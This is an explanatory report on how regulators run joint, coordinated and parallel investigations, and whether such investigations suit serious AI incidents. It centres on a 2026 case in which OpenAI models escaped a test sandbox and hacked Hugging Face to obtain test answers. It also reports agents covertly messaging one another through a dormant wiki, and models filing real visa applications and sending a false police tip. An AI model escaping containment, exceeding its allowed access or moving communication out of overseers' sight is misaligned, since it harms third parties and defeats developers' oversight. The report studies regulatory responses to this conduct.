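# Joint investigations by regulators with overlapping powers, and whether they could handle serious AI incidents

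## What a joint investigation is and why regulators use one

In a joint investigation, two or more regulators gather evidence about the same events under one agreed plan, but each applies its own law and keeps its own power to decide. Regulators investigate jointly when one company's conduct falls under several laws or reaches several countries. The company or body under investigation may deal with a single contact and answer a single set of questions, but it can still receive several decisions.

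### Joint, coordinated and parallel investigations

Regulators can work together more or less closely. Three terms mark the main degrees:

- A joint investigation has one plan. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy offices of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta examined OpenAI's ChatGPT in this way and presented their findings together, as Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, explained.
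- Coordinated investigations stay separate, but the regulators align their scope, timing or requests. When the DNA-sequencing company Illumina tried to buy PacBio, the British and US competition authorities each ran a review, held regular calls and exchanged information, according to OECD/ICN (2021), a survey report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the International Competition Network.
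- Parallel investigations concern the same events and have no shared plan. The inquiries that followed the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI models into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, look parallel so far: California served OpenAI with one subpoena, as reported by Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and Delaware with another, as reported by Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

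Real cases mix these forms. In 2015 intruders took data from about 36 million accounts on Ashley Madison, a dating website based in Canada with users in more than 50 countries. The Canadian and Australian privacy regulators investigated jointly, with Canada as the only point of contact for the company, and issued one report. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran its own inquiry. *An Enforcement Cooperation Handbook* (2021), from the Global Privacy Assembly, calls the American inquiry "parallel", but "coordinated" describes it better because the three regulators shared the company's answers and visited its premises together. Authorities described as running "parallel" inquiries in a press release may therefore still be sharing evidence.

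The Assembly, an international forum of privacy regulators, also advises on when to use each form. A joint investigation suits a case that carries a high risk of harm or affects many people, where each regulator has jurisdiction and would otherwise investigate alone, and where the relevant laws are fairly similar. Separate but coordinated investigations suit cases where statutes require the regulators to send their own notices or publish their own findings, where one regulator started months before the other, or where the two want to pursue materially different issues.

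Regulators can address some problems without a formal investigation. In July 2020, six privacy regulators wrote an open letter to video-conferencing companies about the risks of the sudden move to remote work. Microsoft, Cisco, Zoom and Google replied and then met the regulators. Houseparty, the fifth recipient, did not reply to the group. A letter takes little time or money, but it depends on the recipient's willingness to cooperate.

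### Two kinds of overlap

Regulators' powers can overlap when similar statutes in different territories apply to the same company, as in the Ashley Madison case. In a larger example from the United States, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI in June 2026 over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

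Different statutes can also apply to the same conduct within one territory. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that Facebook had abused its dominant position through the way it collected and combined users' data. Its reasoning relied partly on European data protection law, which it does not normally enforce, so it asked the federal and Hamburg data protection commissioners for help. The Global Privacy Assembly describes their help as, in effect, a second opinion for the competition authority, while the two commissioners gained insight into its investigation.

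An AI incident can easily produce both overlaps at once. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages appointments for hospitals in two countries. After an update, the agent begins to cancel urgent scans to free up slots and emails some patients' records to the wrong clinics. In the first country, the privacy regulator can investigate the misdirected records, the medical regulator can investigate the cancelled scans, and the consumer regulator can investigate the company's advertised promise that a person checks every cancellation. The second country has a counterpart for each regulator, so six authorities have grounds to act on one software update. All six will want the same logs, the same version of the model and interviews with the same few engineers.

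### What counts as a serious AI incident

The hospital case also shows why definitions matter. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definition of an AI incident: an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm must be of one of four types:

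- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Harm to property includes financial and reputational losses to organisations. Harm caused by several AI agents interacting also counts. An incident is serious if, for example, someone dies or suffers serious harm to health, or if infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction judge seriousness. This makes the definition easy to accept, but two countries may disagree about whether the same event is serious.

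The OECD classifies near misses separately as AI hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident. If a nurse notices the cancelled scans before any patient comes to harm, the missed scans are a hazard, though the leaked records may still be an incident. This distinction is awkward for someone planning an inquiry, because the fault in the update is the same in both cases and investigators could learn just as much from it. Aviation rules cover incidents as well as accidents for that reason. For an inquiry, it is therefore better to define a serious AI incident as an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or takes significant harmful actions that nobody instructed. Individual statutes define the term more narrowly.

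*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a reporting form based on the OECD definitions, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Because the form uses common terms, two regulators that receive such reports can at least tell whether they are looking at the same event before either opens a case.

### Enforcement investigations and safety investigations

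An enforcement investigation decides whether someone broke a law, and it may end in an order, a fine or a settlement. A safety investigation looks for causes in order to prevent a repeat. The standard model for safety investigations is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) reproduces the annex's wording, which makes prevention the sole objective and adds that it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability".

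The two types of investigator would ask different questions about the hospital agent. An enforcement investigator would ask whether the company tested the update as the law required and whether its advertising was true. Even if the company had broken no rule, a safety investigator would ask why the agent came to treat urgent scans as spare capacity and why no one at the hospitals noticed. Engineers who expected the interview to end in a fine would also have good reason to tell an enforcement investigator little, which is why aviation law protects some safety evidence from disclosure.

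This distinction affects which authorities can investigate together. Privacy, competition and consumer authorities all enforce laws, so they can pool evidence on roughly similar terms. An inquiry that also included a safety body would have to reconcile two purposes from the start.

### Three traditions of working together

Privacy regulators cooperate voluntarily under a global arrangement that dates from 2014, and their handbook lets each authority decide how far to take part. Newer agreements follow the same pattern. The Global CBPR Forum's *Global CAPE* (2023), an arrangement among privacy enforcement bodies, includes cooperation through "parallel or joint investigations" among its goals. The regulators also keep in touch between cases. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *IEWG Annual Report 2025* (2025), the Assembly's enforcement working group held a closed session on enforcement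 that year and updated a map of transnational cases. This cooperation is workable because privacy statutes resemble one another, especially in their security requirements, so the Assembly regards global data breaches as excellent candidates for joint work. In 2021 it was much more cautious about cooperation with other types of regulator, which it described as being in its "nascent stages". The privacy tradition is therefore a good guide to how the two privacy regulators in different countries could work together in the hospital case, but a weaker guide for the three different types of regulator within one country.

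Competition authorities have more legal tools for cooperation: bilateral agreements, regional networks such as the one inside the European Union, national laws that permit the exchange of evidence, and waivers by which a company lets authorities share its confidential information with each other. In a 2014 recommendation, the OECD advised authorities investigating the same practice or merger to coordinate where they agree that it serves their interests, while leaving each free to decide independently. Cooperation works best in merger control. When the chemical companies Dow and DuPont merged in 2017, authorities in eight jurisdictions cleared the deal on conditions that they had worked together to align. Companies that want to merge need approval in every important market, so they have a reason to sign waivers and help the authorities coordinate. A company that faces an accusation has less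 reason to help because it has no deal to save, and the same would be true of an AI developer after an incident.

In aviation, a treaty annex, Annex 13, names the states that may take part in an accident investigation: the state where the accident occurred, and the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture. According to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the state of occurrence may delegate all or part of the work to another state or to a regional body, and each of the other participating states may appoint an accredited representative. A state with a special interest, for example because many of its citizens were on board, may send an expert. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* lists what that expert can do: visit the scene, see the factual information that the investigating state releases and receive the final report. IFALPA's *ICAO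 Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary for pilots, explains that the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture must promptly hand over relevant information about the aircraft and crew once they learn of the accident. By contrast, privacy and competition authorities have to negotiate many of these points case by case.

### What regulators gain and what they pay

The most obvious benefit of a joint investigation is that regulators duplicate less work. One authority can run the forensic analysis for the whole group, which matters when few of them have the equipment or staff. The party under investigation also benefits, because it answers one detailed request instead of the six it might otherwise have received.

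A shared inquiry also gives the regulators one set of facts. If each interviews the company separately, the company may give different answers to the same question, leaving the regulators with conflicting evidence. The Global Privacy Assembly's handbook recommends joint meetings with the respondent partly for this reason. But separate questioning can also expose inconsistencies, provided that the regulators are allowed to compare the answers. According to the same handbook, investigators in the Ashley Madison case learned something useful by comparing what the company had told the FTC with what it had told Canada and Australia.

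Two regulators that work from the same evidence and discuss their analysis are also less likely to order incompatible changes. In the hospital case, one regulator might order the company to delete the misdirected records while another orders it to keep everything the agent sent. A joint investigation does not remove such conflicts, because each statute still has its own requirements, but it reveals them before anyone signs an order.

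The costs are easier to document than the savings. In the 2019 survey behind the OECD/ICN report, 54% of the competition authorities that answered the question named resources as a main cost of cooperation, 35% named time and delay, and 24% named the administrative burden of communication and coordination. One authority's five-person international unit spent a significant part of its time on translation. A slow partner could also cause some authorities to miss statutory deadlines for merger reviews. One respondent warned that companies that would otherwise report their own wrongdoing in return for leniency may stay silent if they know the information will reach other countries with the power to fine them. An AI developer could decide not to report an incident voluntarily for the same reason.

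Most of the authorities nevertheless said that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which is good evidence that regulators find cooperation worthwhile. But these are the opinions of officials, many of whom have established partners, and they do not compare the results of joint and separate cases, so they are weak evidence of how much cooperation saves.

The same authorities ranked legal limits as the most important obstacle, with 61% of those who rated them giving them high importance. In a 2016 case, for example, Norway's competition authority wanted evidence from a party in Denmark. Because Norway is outside the EU, the EU's rules gave the Danish authority no basis to carry out an inspection on Norway's behalf, and the agreement between the two countries covered only notifications and the exchange of confidential information. The Norwegian authority took formal action only in Norway and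 asked the party in Denmark to cooperate voluntarily. A revised agreement closed this gap in 2017, but too late for that case.

A joint inquiry is therefore limited by the legal powers of whichever regulator it must rely on at each step. Weaknesses elsewhere matter less because partners can make up for them. A regulator that cannot impose fines, for example, gains a good deal from working with one that can. Missing powers over evidence are harder to work around. If an AI developer keeps its logs and models in one country, and the regulator there cannot compel the developer to produce them for foreign partners, adding more regulators brings staff and public attention but does not help the inquiry obtain that evidence.

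## How one AI incident reached many regulators

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to leave the environment or attack another company. By early November, the European Commission and the attorneys general of 17 US states had sent OpenAI demands or requests about the intrusion or the security of its models. Probably no law had required OpenAI to report the intrusion to them.

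### How the authorities found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement but did not yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026).

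OpenAI did not notice the hacking until well after Hugging Face, the victim, had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face is a technology company with the skills to detect such an attack, but a school or a small clinic might have noticed nothing. The authorities would then have depended entirely on OpenAI to report the attack.

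On 31 July a European Commission official told reporters that OpenAI had informed the Commission before going public, as had Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations. This account comes from an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, so it needs some caution. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

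Early public accounts differed on basic facts. OpenAI mentioned two models, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, while Bloomberg counted three. KQED described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, but Reuters described an attack lasting days. Only the two companies' logs could settle these points.

### The duty to report in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". If the intrusion qualified, OpenAI's notice was due by 5 August at the latest. The state does not have to publish such notices, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI sent one.

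Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the intrusion with the statute's definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nothing of that kind had happened. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer, and an incident must meet every element of it:

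- **Deception.** The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models got around their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which may count. But they may also have simply used every available means to solve the task, and public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
- **Setting.** The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running an evaluation, but it meant to measure hacking skills in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, it had not planned for an attack on a real company, so they considered this element arguably met.
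- **Risk.** The behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the hardest element to satisfy. A model that can hack on its own could do more damage, but the same is true of most improvements in capability. With no injuries and limited financial loss, the intrusion was a long way from the mass harm that the statute describes.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to produce the deceptive behaviour in question, so KQED read it too broadly when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI has a better argument on the risk element.

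The definition also has a practical flaw. An authority needs the logs to decide whether a model deceived its developer, but it receives nothing until the developer has decided that its own incident qualifies, based on evidence nobody else has seen. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than the date and a short summary, so the state would still have to investigate to learn what happened.

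New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. Neither was in force in July. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's at the start of the same year, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York will require a report within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline will bring reports in sooner, but it will not clarify whether an incident like this one must be reported.

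### The duty to report in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most powerful class the Act regulates, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

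Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) probably did not cover the intrusion. That duty applies to providers of models already on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI was testing internally, and it said the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never released.

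But OpenAI had also used GPT-5.6 Sol. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, points out that this model was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and to report serious incidents involving it. The case for a duty to report is strong if GPT-5.6 Sol carried out much of the attack, but Küsters's argument is harder to answer if the unreleased model did nearly everything. An investigator might therefore have to reconstruct the attack in detail just to establish whether Article 55 applied.

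The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, but its models ended up acting on another company's live systems. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give enough legal certainty. The Commission's interpretation would close much of the gap, but until a court or formal guidance confirms it, a developer can still argue that it need not report what happens during internal tests.

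OpenAI seems to have told the Commission anyway. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that described the contact as a notification under the AI Act. A company can notify a regulator as a precaution, so this does not show that OpenAI accepted a legal duty to notify. The AI Office could not yet enforce such a duty, because its powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August.

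### The inquiries that followed

The first collective response in the United States came from state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law and, in many states, privacy law. On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material and warned that courts could impose sanctions if it lost any. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop this type of hacking test until it could show that it could run one safely.

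The press releases differ on which states' attorneys general signed the letter. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) lists the same 15 states as the letter: Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Texas and Utah. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists Alaska in place of Arkansas, but the Arkansas attorney general's signature is on the letter.

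Alabama was the first of the 15 to announce a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced it on 24 August and said the investigation would examine whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is dated 20 August and required answers by 14 September.

California had a stronger starting position. In 2025 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. California may therefore be able to ask whether OpenAI kept its promises even if SB 53 did not require a report. Politico reported in early September that Bonta had opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob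 Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". On 1 October he announced a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* also refers to a series of incidents. Delaware, which had also approved the restructuring, served its own subpoena, as Baker reported on 2 November.

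In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies worldwide, so they were more like an industry survey than an investigation of one event.

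On 9 October the European Commission's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting about losses of control over models, according to the Commission. On the same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation into both companies. According to the Euronews report, as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. It is unclear whether the Office then sent new requests or these reports refer to the ones from August.

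| Authority | Date in 2026 | Legal basis | What it demanded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa | 3 August | State and federal law, including consumer protection and privacy statutes | Preservation of 11 categories of material, protection for whistleblowers, a halt to similar tests | Iowa Attorney General |
| Alabama Attorney General | Issued 20 August, announced 24 August | Section 8-19-9 of the Code of Alabama | Written answers and documents under 16 requests | Alabama Attorney General |
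| AI Office | 24 August | EU AI Act | Information from more than 30 companies, with extra questions on Article 55 for some | Mätzler and MLex |
| California Attorney General | Inquiry reported in early September, subpoena announced 1 October | Investigative subpoena; the exact statute is unclear | Evidence on cybersecurity risks, including the intrusion | Law360 |
| AI Office | Reported 9 and 14 October | EU AI Act | Information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain and test models | Constantin |
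| Delaware Department of Justice | Reported 2 November | Investigative subpoena; the exact statute is unclear | Evidence from OpenAI after the intrusion | Baker |

No data protection authority appears to have announced an inquiry into the intrusion. One reason may be that it was still unclear in July whether the models had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If they did take personal data, privacy regulators in several countries could have grounds to act.

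None of the inquiries appears to have merged with another. The 15 attorneys general first sent a joint letter, but Alabama then issued its own subpoena, under its own statute and with its own deadline. By early December, no authority seems to have published findings about the intrusion or announced a penalty. Alabama's deadline had passed without any public account of what OpenAI handed over, and the California, Delaware and EU inquiries all seemed to be open.

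States have already worked together against OpenAI. New York and Colorado were among the leaders of a large multistate investigation of the company that was already under way in June, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. On 14 October, eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits over the way OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. The attorneys general may also be sharing information about the Hugging Face case in private, but nothing public suggests a common plan for gathering evidence, so their inquiries into it are still best described as "parallel".

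### Repeated demands and missing questions

The two American documents that are public overlap heavily. Ten of the 11 categories in the states' letter have a close counterpart among Alabama's 16 requests, and five are almost word for word the same. Both cover how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, its rules for safe testing, earlier intrusions by its models, and notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself.

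This repetition does little harm within one state, because a company first preserves material and then produces it. It would do more harm if the other 14 signatories sent subpoenas based on the same list. Alabama's instructions on file formats and metadata alone take up six pages, and another state with different instructions could make OpenAI prepare the same documents again.

The AI Office's questions partly overlap with Alabama's. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the office asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which is also central to Alabama's request for a description of OpenAI's safety measures. The texts of the California and Delaware subpoenas would show whether OpenAI has had to answer this question for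 all four authorities.

Alabama also ordered OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. This could conflict with the earlier letter, in which the 15 attorneys general demanded that nobody at the company suffer for whistleblowing. Investigators have good reason to want those names, but the order requires OpenAI to compile a list of its internal critics. A joint plan could have let employees contact the investigators directly.

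Arnold and Llerena listed the questions that mattered most in July, some of which came from the researcher Stephen Casper. The questions were how hard it was to leave the test environment, what prompts and incentives OpenAI had given the models, how the models differed from the public versions, and whether there had been earlier warnings. No incident reporting law entitled an authority to detailed answers. Alabama's subpoena later covered much of this by demanding all documents about the intrusion and the testing that led to it.

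Other questions on their list are about when OpenAI would restart testing, what safeguards it would use, and what it still did not understand about the models. None of Alabama's 16 requests is for a restart plan. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the tests but could not compel it to by letter. In August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal. That may have made later tests safer, but it also meant OpenAI was about to change the systems that investigators wanted to understand.

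Under consumer protection law, Alabama's attorney general must eventually connect the evidence to a deceptive trade practice, and OpenAI could object that an internal test of an unreleased model is not trade. The AI Office can evaluate models as well as request information, but only where the AI Act applies, so the dispute over Article 2(8) could limit its inquiry too. None of the published demands requires OpenAI to repeat the test under observation, though that may be the best way to learn whether the models would do the same thing again.

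All the known demands went to OpenAI or to AI developers in general, but Hugging Face holds much of the evidence, because its logs record what the models did once they reached its systems. Hugging Face voluntarily published a technical timeline. Alabama used that timeline and OpenAI's blog post to define the events under investigation, so it began with the companies' version of the facts, though it added a broad clause covering related intrusions in July.

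### When the event, its discovery and the notice are months apart

Two further sets of disclosures that autumn showed how late an authority may hear of an incident. The first concerned a dormant German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had occupied for two months in the spring. The agents wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters established that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

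OpenAI also sent the Commission an incident report, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". It is also unclear whether either of the deadlines in the code of practice applied, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The argument about unreleased models might apply here too, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents ran on one.

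Anthropic's disclosures came in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. In a separate case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

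| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | July 2026 | Hugging Face found it first; OpenAI learned later that its models were responsible | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI went public on 21 July |
| German wiki | Spring 2026, over two months | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before they confirmed it | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September; the date of its report to the Commission is not public |
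| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | Date unclear | Anthropic told the government and disclosed the case publicly in October |
| False police tip | July 2026 | Late September | Anthropic told the police in early October |

The police tip shows why these dates need separate entries. Anthropic took about two months to notice what its model had done, then only a week or two to tell the police. Under a rule like California's, which counts 15 days from discovery, the notice would probably have counted as prompt if the incident had been reportable at all. A deadline that starts at discovery puts no pressure on a company to detect incidents sooner.

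An authority that opens an inquiry should therefore ask for all three dates and the records that support them. It should also ask who discovered the activity. In the Hugging Face and wiki cases, people outside OpenAI did, which is evidence about how well the company monitored its models.

The US government responded to Anthropic's disclosures within days. A White House task force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published guidance on handling them, including how to preserve evidence. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face intrusion would fit that definition much more easily than SB 53's, but the law does not require developers to follow the guidance.

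## Deciding who investigates and who leads

No authority appears to have led the inquiries into the Hugging Face intrusion, and the American and European authorities had no rule for choosing a lead. Older fields have such rules. In EU data protection law, the lead depends on where a company makes its decisions. In aviation it depends on where the accident occurred, and in shipping the states concerned have to agree on who leads.

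To compare these rules, suppose that a company in California built the hospital agent that cancels urgent scans and sends patients' records to the wrong clinics. The model runs on rented servers in Ireland, but the company has no office in Europe. The harmed patients are in Canada and France.

### Competition and data protection

The EU's competition authorities divide cases under a notice that the European Commission issued in 2004. An authority is well placed to act if it meets three conditions together:

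- the conduct has substantial effects on competition in its territory, or takes place or originates there;
- the authority can end the whole infringement and punish it adequately;
- it can gather the evidence, if necessary with help from other authorities.

The authority that receives the complaint or starts first usually keeps the case. If the case has to move to another authority, the authorities should normally settle the move within two months. Two or three authorities may act in parallel when one alone could not end the infringement, and they may name one of them as lead. The Commission is particularly well placed to act when the conduct affects competition in more than three member states. Once it opens proceedings, the national authorities lose their power to act on the case under EU competition law.

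The notice covers only competition cases inside the EU, but its conditions are useful for any inquiry. In the hospital case, France meets the first condition because patients were harmed there. The other two are harder to meet. A French order could stop the agent in French hospitals but not in Canadian ones, and the engineers and test records are in California. The Californian authority is therefore best able to stop the agent everywhere and collect the evidence, but it does not belong to the network.

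The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a more rigid rule. Under Article 56, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads on data processing that crosses borders within the EU. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office takes the decisions about personal data. Under Article 60, the lead investigates and sends the other authorities a draft decision, and they have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the lead rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

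The rented servers do not make the Irish authority the lead, because under the GDPR's recitals technical equipment is not in itself a main establishment. A company with no EU office has no lead authority, so the French data protection authority could act in France without waiting for its counterparts. If the company opened a European headquarters in Dublin and made its decisions about data processing there, the Irish authority could lead. The French authority could still ask to keep the case if only patients in France were substantially affected, and the Irish authority would have three weeks to decide whether to take it over.

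Who investigates and who leads also depends on the respondent. A hospital normally decides why it processes patients' records, and the AI company may be processing them only on the hospital's behalf. The French authority could then investigate the French hospital directly, but the fault would still be in software from California.

Article 62 of the GDPR comes closest to a joint investigation. It lets staff from several data protection authorities work together in "joint operations", and authorities from countries where many people are likely to be substantially affected have a right to take part. Visiting officers can use investigative powers only as far as the host country's law allows, and only with the host's staff present. Authorities have seldom used the article, probably in part because Article 60 already lets them comment on the lead authority's draft decision without sending anyone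 abroad. It could be more useful in an AI incident, because a French specialist could be present when Irish officers examined a server.

### Accidents in the air and at sea

Under Annex 13, the state where an aircraft accident occurred must open the investigation, and other states connected with the aircraft may take part. If nobody can place the accident in any state's territory, such as when the aircraft came down on the high seas, the state of registry investigates.

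A crash has one site, but the hospital incident has at least three. If the accident "occurred" where patients were harmed, Canada and France would each have to investigate the same faulty update. If it occurred where the software ran, Ireland would investigate, although its only link to the incident is a rented data centre. The United States would be entitled to take part as the state of design and manufacture. Annex 13 gives that right only to countries, so California's officials could take part only if the federal government appointed them. Falling back on the state of registry would not work, because no country registers AI models as it registers aircraft.

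Shipping has a more flexible rule. The Casualty Investigation Code of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, took effect in 2010. The state whose flag a ship flies must ensure that someone investigates every very serious casualty, meaning the loss of the ship, a death or severe damage to the environment. If a casualty happens in another state's waters, the flag state and the coastal state must consult and try to agree on which of them will investigate. Until they agree, each keeps its rights and duties. A flag state can fulfil its duty by taking full part in another state's investigation, so it has one less reason to insist on a separate inquiry.

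The code defines a "substantially interested state" broadly, including states whose citizens died or were seriously injured and states that hold important information. By analogy, Canada and France would qualify through their patients, and the United States and Ireland through the records held there. All four would have a place in the inquiry, but the code would not determine which should lead. If the talks failed, there would be no flag state with a duty to act.

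### Volunteers among the American states

No statute allocates multistate cases among state attorneys general in the United States. A few volunteer to lead, often because they have the staff, relevant experience or many affected residents. They form an executive committee that directs the inquiry and negotiates with the company for the group. Each state still relies on its own consumer protection law and decides for itself whether to sign a settlement.

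In June 2026 the states investigating OpenAI, with New York and Colorado among the leaders, subpoenaed internal documents on subjects including its advertising, as ABA Journal reported. Florida sued alone, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI and its chief executive of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. No executive committee could have stopped Florida from suing. A state that acts alone can move faster and control its own claims, but the company then must defend itself in several places and cannot settle everything with the committee.

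In the hospital case, California would be the obvious state to volunteer because the company is there. Other states would have little reason to join, since none of their residents were harmed. The committee could talk to Canadian and French authorities, but those authorities could not become members the way another state can.

| Rule | Who would lead on the hospital agent | What the rule leaves open |
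|---|---|---|
| EU competition notice, by analogy | France, if it could obtain the evidence from California | How to stop the harm in Canada |
| GDPR | Nobody while the company has no EU office; possibly Ireland if it had a headquarters there | The cancelled scans themselves, and everything in Canada |
| Annex 13 | Canada and France, or Ireland, depending on where the incident "occurred" | Which place counts, and who acts if nobody can say |
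| IMO code | Whichever of the four countries they agree on | What happens if they do not agree |
| US multistate practice | California, if it volunteers | Any formal role for foreign authorities |

The IMO code is the best starting point for an incident like this because it includes every country with a real interest and does not require the incident to have happened in one place. But talks can drag on while the company changes its systems. An agreement among AI regulators would therefore need a deadline and a default rule, for example that the authority best able to secure the logs leads until the others agree on someone else. The competition notice's two-month period would be too long, but its three conditions would still help the authorities decide who should take over.

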